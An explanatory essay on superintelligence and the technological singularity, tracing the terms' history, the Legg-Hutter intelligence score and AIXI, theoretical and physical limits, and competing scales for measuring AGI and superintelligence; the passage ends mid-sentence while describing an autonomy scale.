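# Superintelligence and the technological singularity as endpoints of a scale of machine intelligence

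## What do "superintelligence" and "singularity" mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability far above that of humans in virtually all intellectual work. The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to predict what will happen. In a stricter, mathematical sense, it is growth without limit in a finite time. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often place both at the top of a single scale. Narrow programs, which do one thing such as play chess, are at the bottom. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches a typical human on most cognitive tasks, is higher. Superintelligence is above AGI, and the singularity is beside or beyond superintelligence. Whether such a scale exists, and whether both ideas belong on it, depends in part on how the two terms are defined. Neither has a settled definition,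 and "singularity" is used in at least three senses.

### The history of the two words

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so one that excelled only at chess would not qualify. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

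Good opened the paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Much of the paper concerns the brain. Good thought that nobody could design such a machine without understanding human thought better, and he offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells embody memory and meaning. He also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. That guess has held up better than his prediction that someone would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

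The term "singularity" has a separate origin. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, which he recounted after describing von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its present interest in science. The passage does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata.

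Both men would have known the phrase's technical meaning. In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. If von Neumann meant the term strictly, he was describing a breakdown of regularity more than a quantity rising rapidly, but one remembered sentence is not enough to tell whether he did.

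Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought the two ideas together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which argued that technology would create minds of greater than human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for three decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

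Vinge called the event a singularity because people who reached it would have to discard their old models of the world. Some of his evidence came from science fiction, his own field, where careful writers had once been able to place unknowable futures millions of years away but now found that they couldn't extrapolate past a much nearer point. He read von Neumann as thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, humanity would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

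The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to many more readers and used it more loosely. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), available on his Kurzweil Library website, he defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly altered. This definition doesn't mention superhuman minds, though Kurzweil does expect human and machine intelligence to merge. He dated the Singularity to about 2045 and predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates.

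The later date has less support than its precision suggests. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by the research group AI Impacts, traces the date to a hardware trend and a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society. On Kurzweil's trend, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world was already spending more than 10¹¹ dollars a year on computation, which would buy 10²⁵ computations per second at that price. The trend gives a date for reaching that amount of computing, but Kurzweil had to guess how much computing it would take to transform human life.

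The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the modern meaning of "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not consider them intellects and because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book defines superintelligence slightly differently, as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest.

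Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, avoided the word "singularity" because he thought that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired almost religious associations with technological utopia. He preferred to write about the intelligence explosion and the prospect of machine superintelligence.

These definitions of superintelligence all rely on phrases such as "far surpass", "much smarter" and "greatly exceeds", which leave open both how large the gap with human intelligence is and what it consists of. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If not, speed and quality are different things, and a machine could have an enormous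 amount of one with little of the other. The definitions provide no way to combine the two into a single measure.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Before Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky had also grown frustrated with the word "singularity". In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, he sorted its uses into three schools and separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each. He credited Vinge with coining the term, although Ulam had used it in print decades earlier.

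**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when new technologies will arrive.

**The event horizon** is named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer sees nothing. According to this school, which is Vinge's, technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all technology so far, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

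**The intelligence explosion** is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. It holds that better minds make better technology, so technology that can make better minds creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop the process.

Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computer power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting something that the event horizon school considers unpredictable. They are also assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break.

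Two of the strong claims also have weaknesses of their own. The argument for an absolute horizon uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It correctly holds that predicting Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as Deep Blue. But a poor player can still confidently predict that Deep Blue will beat him. Unpredictability of this sort therefore comes in degrees, because someone who can't predict a superior mind's choices may still know something about the outcome.

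Accelerating change is hard to use as a definition of the singularity because an exponential curve has no special point. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in equal intervals of time, and the "knee" where its curve seems to turn upward moves when the axes are rescaled. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time. A singularity in the strict mathematical sense requires the doublings to come faster and faster. If one doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years.

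### An amount of ability and a way of changing

Superintelligence is a property of a system at a given moment, whereas a singularity, in each of the three senses, concerns a course of events. The difference is like that between an aircraft's altitude and its rate of climb, so in principle either could occur without the other.

If each gain in AI ability takes more research than the one before, machines might surpass the best human minds slowly, over many decades, and people would have time to notice each step and adjust to it. The resulting system would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without an intelligence explosion or a sudden acceleration. The event horizon is harder to separate from superintelligence. If people cannot foresee what a smarter mind will do, then superintelligence creates an event horizon however slowly it arrives.

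Ulam's sentence, read literally, describes the reverse case, a singularity without superintelligence, since it mentions only technology and ways of life. Economic history gives this idea some support. Bostrom reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in successive eras: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Growth that fast would overturn human life, and the projection is based only on past growth, with no assumptions about minds. Bostrom adds, however, that it is hard to imagine an economy doubling in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones.

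A vast workforce of AI systems, each no more capable than a person, might bring about a singularity without superintelligence. Whether it would count as one depends on how superintelligence is defined. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes bodies such as companies, however much they achieve together, while some later writers treat millions of copies working in parallel as a single superintelligence. The two ideas are therefore more clearly independent in logic than in practice.

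Superintelligence and the singularity are most closely linked when the singularity is understood as an intelligence explosion, because intelligence is then what grows. The process could still reach a limit and stop early. Writers also disagree about which comes first. In Good's account, the ultraintelligent machine causes the explosion, whereas many later authors start the feedback from roughly human-level AI and treat superintelligence as the result.

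### The picture of a continuum

Bostrom compared the development of AI to a railway on which human-level intelligence is one station and superhuman intelligence is the next, a short distance farther along. He thought the train would probably rush through the first without stopping. The fullest recent version of this picture is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper posted in June and revised in November. It describes a "continuum of machine intelligence" that runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) through artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI that outperforms large organisations of human experts, to a theoretical maximum called Universal AI. Its fourteen authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who devised the theory of that maximum. The paper discusses four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing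 power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. It makes no firm forecast, but argues that nobody can rule out continued acceleration, and that society may therefore face a series of transformations rather than the single step many people imagine at the arrival of AGI.

The continuum is based on a hypothetical measure, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, which the authors say they do not use literally. They expect actual systems to have uneven abilities, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Their glossary uses different names for the endpoint of the continuum and the endpoint of runaway growth. Universal AI is the endpoint of the continuum, the most ability that any agent could have. "Singularity" means either infinite growth in finite time or the theoretical endpoint of an unbounded, rapid take-off,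 where take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a system. Raw compute understates progress, because a better algorithm can reach the same benchmark score with less of it. Researchers therefore also use *effective compute*, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. If a new method halves the computing a task needs, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar has historically grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of six or seven for higher spending and better algorithms.

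*Recursive self-improvement* is the modern name for the loop in Good's argument, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. They can help, for example, by writing better algorithms, running experiments or producing training data for the next system. Despite the word "self", no program has to rewrite its own code, and people may remain in the loop. Such a loop does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues point out that these iterations often level off as returns diminish, or degenerate when a system trains repeatedly on its own output.

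## Does machine intelligence have a theoretical maximum?

The continuum that Genewein and colleagues describe rests on the Legg-Hutter score, a formula that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published almost twenty years earlier. It is the only formal scale of intelligence with a proven maximum. The proof is short because AIXI, the formal version of Universal AI, has the highest score almost by definition. It is harder to say how much the proof shows about real machines, since no computer can run AIXI and the ranking depends on a technical choice that nobody has found a neutral way to make.

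### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of the phrase mathematically.

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, whether a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An *environment* is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game or a maze. The two take turns: the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. The rewards represent the goal. In a chess environment, for instance, a win might pay 1 and everything else 0. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to find out from experience what pays. The score of an agent π is

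Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. This includes environments with chance events, provided that a program can calculate the odds. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1. The other term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of the environment in the sum.

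K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it when run on a particular idealised computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with K = 11 has a weight of 1/2,048.

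The weights must be unequal, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose theirs to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests depend on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

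Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment can be complex but easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does, and a few lines of code can define a very hard puzzle.

The formula puts narrow systems near the bottom. Deep Blue plays chess very well, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores little in any other. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, would score higher. They did not know how a human would score. People can exploit the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing human senses, and they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The scale therefore has a proven maximum but no agreed score for human-level intelligence, and Genewein and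 colleagues set their thresholds for AGI and ASI informally.

### AIXI, the agent at the top

The score grew out of AIXI's equations, which Hutter published in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with an initial weight of 2^(−K). After each observation, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, raising those of hypotheses that predicted the observation and setting those of hypotheses that ruled it out to zero. To choose an action, it considers every possible sequence of actions and responses up to its time horizon, weights them by its current beliefs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

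One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why looking ahead matters. An agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger reward on the next turn as it slides down. Over two turns, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks only one turn ahead will rest. AIXI also tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to bring more reward later, so it needs no separate instruction to explore.

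At the outset, AIXI maximises expected reward under the weights 2^(−K). This quantity is the Legg-Hutter score, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. The result applies to intelligence only to the extent that the score measures it.

The result is also about average performance across environments, so AIXI does not get the highest reward in every one. Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised system may outperform it on a particular benchmark. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so it is fair to compare it with a training method, or with a trained model only if AIXI has seen the same training data.

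The intelligence score has a finite upper bound. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) scale rewards to run from 0 to 1 and note that every agent then scores strictly between those values, because one computable environment always gives full reward and another always gives none. Anything that grows without limit must therefore be something other than this score.

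Nobody can build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for a given output requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop and give that output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. A search can lower an estimate of K but can't confirm that the estimate is final. For the same reason, nobody can compute the exact score of a real agent. *Can machines think efficiently?* (2025) points out that no general procedure can even decide whether one program beats another on every question.

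Computable agents can still come as close to the maximum score as one likes without reaching it, as the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ... approaches 1. Leike and Hutter prove this using an agent that has memorised what AIXI would do for the first k steps and then acts arbitrarily. Their version of the score discounts later rewards, so if k is large enough, the steps after it hardly affect the total. The proof shows that such agents exist but does not provide a way to build one. If an environment can send four different signals, a table of AIXI's moves for the first hundred steps needs more than 10⁵⁹ entries, and nobody can compute the moves to fill it in.

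Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a practical test to see whether the definition could serve as a working metric. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approach AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. Training a large model to predict text amounts to training it to compress text, which they regard as a resource-bounded approximation of the predictor inside AIXI. On this view, current methods might get a long way towards general intelligence if developers add planning, though Genewein and colleagues call the argument neither complete nor conclusive.

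### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, as the same instructions can take one line in one programming language and a page in another. This affects the score, as a toy example with three environments shows. Agent A gets a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the other two, while agent B gets 0 in the first and 1 in each of the others.

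| Environment | K on machine 1 | Weight | K on machine 2 | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **A 0.5, B 0.375** | | **A 0.125, B 0.75** | | |

A scores higher than B on machine 1 and lower on machine 2, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. The best possible agent changes too. Suppose the agent must make one irrevocable choice, to go left like A or right like B, before it can tell which environment it is in. An AIXI that uses machine 1 goes left, and an AIXI that uses machine 2 goes right. Each gets the maximum score on its own machine, but the AIXI that uses machine 2 scores 0.375 on machine 1, which is lower than A's score there.

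A theorem seems to limit how much the choice of machine matters. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the machine changes K by at most the interpreter's length. But Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, notes how large that constant can be. An interpreter of only 100 bits would let weights shift by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In the toy example, a shift of two bits is enough to reverse the ranking.

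For pure prediction, the constant is fairly harmless, because a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence corrects the predictor. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that AIXI can have no such guarantee. An agent chooses what it will observe, so bad initial beliefs can stop it from ever collecting the evidence against them.

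Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. The prior comes from a reference machine that gives a large weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the first deviation. Experience doesn't correct this prior, because an agent that always follows the policy can't distinguish that environment from a normal one. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

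For any given reference machine, some version of AIXI therefore scores almost as low as an agent can. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", also gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike conclude that the score is subjective and that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

The usual defence is that such machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings can change with the reference machine, and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and reported that the order of their basic example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines should be considered unnatural.

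"Natural" is hard to define. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to find the machines that others can simulate most easily, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short interpreter on some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine, and it still admits some rigged machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, if the threshold is one in a thousand, ten extra bits are enough to run an ordinary machine's programs on the rigged one, and the interpreter in the other direction is short whenever the favoured policy is simple. "Do nothing" is about as simple as a policy can be, so a limit on complexity would exclude machines rigged to favour elaborate policies but still allow one rigged to favour doing nothing.

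Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, eventually performs as well as possible on average, whichever reference machine is used. But it must sometimes take actions that it predicts will very probably be disastrous, and it can meet the standard by falling into a trap, because no agent could do better from there.

Hernández-Orallo deliberately gives up neutrality by using a large language model as the reference machine. A description is then short if the model assigns its wording a high probability, so the scale reflects human language and knowledge. He also replaces K with Leonid Levin's measure, which is computable because it adds the logarithm of the running time. This gives usable numbers, but the scale depends on one culture and on the particular model.

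Together, these results show that "the most intelligent possible agent" has no meaning until someone chooses the machine, though they do not show that ordinary choices of machine give absurd rankings.

### Is an average over all computable worlds the right target?

Even with an agreed machine, one could object that nobody needs an agent that does well in every world a computer could simulate. The weights strengthen this objection, because two agents could have almost identical scores and still differ greatly at everything people care about. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, for example, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and playing perfectly instead of hopelessly would change an agent's score only around the 300th decimal place.

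In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject the reasoning for giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true. They also argue that "simplicity" is vague and that science finds both simple and complex things, from elementary particles to galaxies.

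Part of the weighting can be justified despite this criticism. Only finitely many environments fall below any given level of complexity, and infinitely many lie above it, so any set of weights with a finite total must become very small for almost all complex environments. But that argument does not justify halving the weight with each bit or giving simple environments most of the total. Legg and Hutter also need unequal weights, because under the "No Free Lunch" theorem all methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem. They answer critics who cite the theorem by saying that their average isn't uniform, which means that the ranking of agents comes from the weights.

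Genewein and colleagues consider narrowing the target to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and somebody would have to decide which tasks count. They prefer a softer version in which developers choose a different reference machine or train an approximate universal predictor on as much data as they can collect from interesting sources. Chess, for example, has a shorter description for a system trained on text about board games than for one with no prior knowledge. The softer version brings the measure closer to useful ability but makes the result depend on the choice of data.

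Another objection is that the class of worlds may be too narrow, since the physical universe might not be computable. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed that consciousness involves uncomputable physics. Legg and Hutter reply that no known physical law requires uncomputability, and that a computable approximation of the universe would still be extremely accurate over a huge range of situations.

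### Agents inside their own world

AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist and compares it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is running his mind. A real machine is part of the world, and events there can damage or rewrite it. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so none of them describes a world that contains it. For the same reason, it cannot correctly model a second AIXI.

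The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this version can fail even when the reward copies the last action, because some sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever learning that rule. But in their proof an adversary chooses those actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that a standard adjustment to the probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments.

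A more promising repair uses *reflective oracles*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped to develop. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and answers randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with access to one can reason about worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, themselves included, and predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Because the true universe is among their hypotheses, the agents' predictions of one another converge on the truth.

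The change alters how an ideal agent behaves. Suppose two identical copies of an AI must each cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its twin's will defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can treat their own choice as evidence of what the twin will do, so they cooperate. Which agent ranks highest on the scale therefore depends on a theory of rational choice as well as on a reference machine.

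Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach with one serious gap. This version still assumes unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

### Limits on machines that people can build

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. But real machines need computing resources, and Genewein and colleagues list the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence.

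Some limits on machine intelligence are physical. No signal travels faster than light, which takes about a fifteenth of a second to get halfway round the Earth, so a mind spread over the planet would have slow connections between its parts. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold, and Bremermann's limit caps processing speed at about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter.

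These ceilings are far above the capacity of any brain or present computer, but they would still limit brute-force search. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit for the age of the universe, would process fewer than 10⁹³ bits, which is only enough to try every combination of about 300 yes-or-no choices.

More ordinary obstacles would probably matter sooner. Experiments on living organisms or economies cannot be sped up unless a precise enough simulation can replace them. Building things uses time, energy and materials. Measurements have finite precision, so some predictions will fail however good the reasoning is. Even a superintelligence would need data to learn, because no system can make fewer prediction mistakes than AIXI's predictor when the mistakes are averaged over all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues concede, however, that it is hard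 to tell from the limits they list whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

Logic sets limits that better hardware can't remove. No computer can solve the halting problem, which makes AIXI uncomputable. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms.

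Limits from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, are less secure because many of them are conjectures. One of these, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, was disproved in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found separate algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every c above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) observe in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published results about the hardness of other problems had relied on the hypothesis.

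The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic have had no practical effect so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of Anthropic's type give no gain below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

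The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. An algorithm can run faster than 2ᶜⁿ for every c and still be far too slow to count as quick. Brunner and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, remains plausible and can support slightly weaker versions of many of the old results. We could infer little about what a superintelligence could do in practice even from a proof that P differs from NP, because such bounds often concern the worst case, and approximate methods often do much better on the problems people need to solve.

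## Where on the scale do people draw the line for superintelligence?

The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum, but nobody knows where human ability lies on it, so it can't show where superintelligence begins. Researchers and companies have drawn up more practical scales that compare machines with people, but they disagree about what to measure and which people to compare against. A machine that counts as superintelligent on one scale may therefore count only as an AGI on another.

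### Percentiles of skilled adults

The levels of driving automation let engineers and regulators discuss self-driving cars without first agreeing on when a car is truly autonomous. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed similar levels for AI. Their levels are based on *performance*, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality*, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

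| Performance | Narrow: a defined task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 0: No AI** | Calculator software, compilers | Computing that relies on people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| **Level 1: Emerging.** On a par with an unskilled person, or slightly better | Simple rule-based systems | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| **Level 2: Competent.** At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | Competent AGI: none in 2023 |
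| **Level 3: Expert.** At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI: none in 2023 |
| **Level 4: Exceptional.** At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI: none in 2023 |
| **Level 5: Superhuman.** Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: none in 2023 |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. To be rated at a level in the right-hand column, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models at Level 1 because they judged that the models wrote short essays at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging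 level for most tasks, including mathematics.

Morris and colleagues place superintelligence at Level 5 in the general column of their scale. A superintelligence would have to be superhuman at a wide range of tasks, whereas AlphaFold outperforms the world's top scientists at only one, predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. They add that a superintelligence might have abilities that people lack, such as communicating with animals. These would count as superhuman because a machine that had them at all would outperform everyone.

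A percentile scale can't distinguish between machines that are better than the best human. Suppose a million people's ability at some skill follows a bell curve. Level 2 starts at the average, Level 3 about 1.3 standard deviations above it, and Level 4 about 2.3. The best of the million people would be at about 4.8, where Level 5 starts, and Level 5 has no upper end. One machine might barely beat that person, while another might beat them as easily as the person would beat a beginner. Both would be at Level 5, because both outperform everyone and a percentile measures only the share of people outperformed.

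### Distance from the best human

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines superintelligence, or "AI++", as machine intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human and "AI" for one at least as intelligent as an average human.

The margin excludes a machine that is only slightly better than the best person, but applying it requires measuring distances in intelligence as well as ranking them. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some test and the most intelligent human scores 100. Superintelligence must be as far above that human as the human is above the mouse, so it starts at 199 if distance means the difference between scores and at 10,000 if it means the ratio. Both measures put the mouse, the human and the machine in the same order, and nothing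 in the definition favours either.

Chalmers openly assumes, as a simplification, that intelligence can be compared between systems. He also treats speed as separate from intelligence, so a human-level machine that ran a million times faster would still be plain AI.

### Scales that stop at human ability

Some scales have no level for superintelligence. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published AI capability indicators that rate AI separately on nine abilities, including language, creativity and the handling of objects. Each ability has five levels, and the highest corresponds to full human ability.

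A more detailed scheme comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI at least equal to a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, they adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and took their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities on the basis of a century of test results. The AGI score covers ten abilities, each worth 10%:

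| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

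Each ability can contribute at most 10% to the score, so the score can't measure ability above the human standard. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later system that is better at mathematics can't score higher on it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give a score for superintelligence and instead use Bostrom's 2014 definition.

### A scale that requires self-improvement

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes an Autonomous AI (AAI) scale that runs from fixed automation at AAI-0 through "full AGI" at AAI-4 to superintelligence at AAI-5. He took inspiration from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. The AAI scale rates a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of beliefs about the world,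 and work done per dollar.

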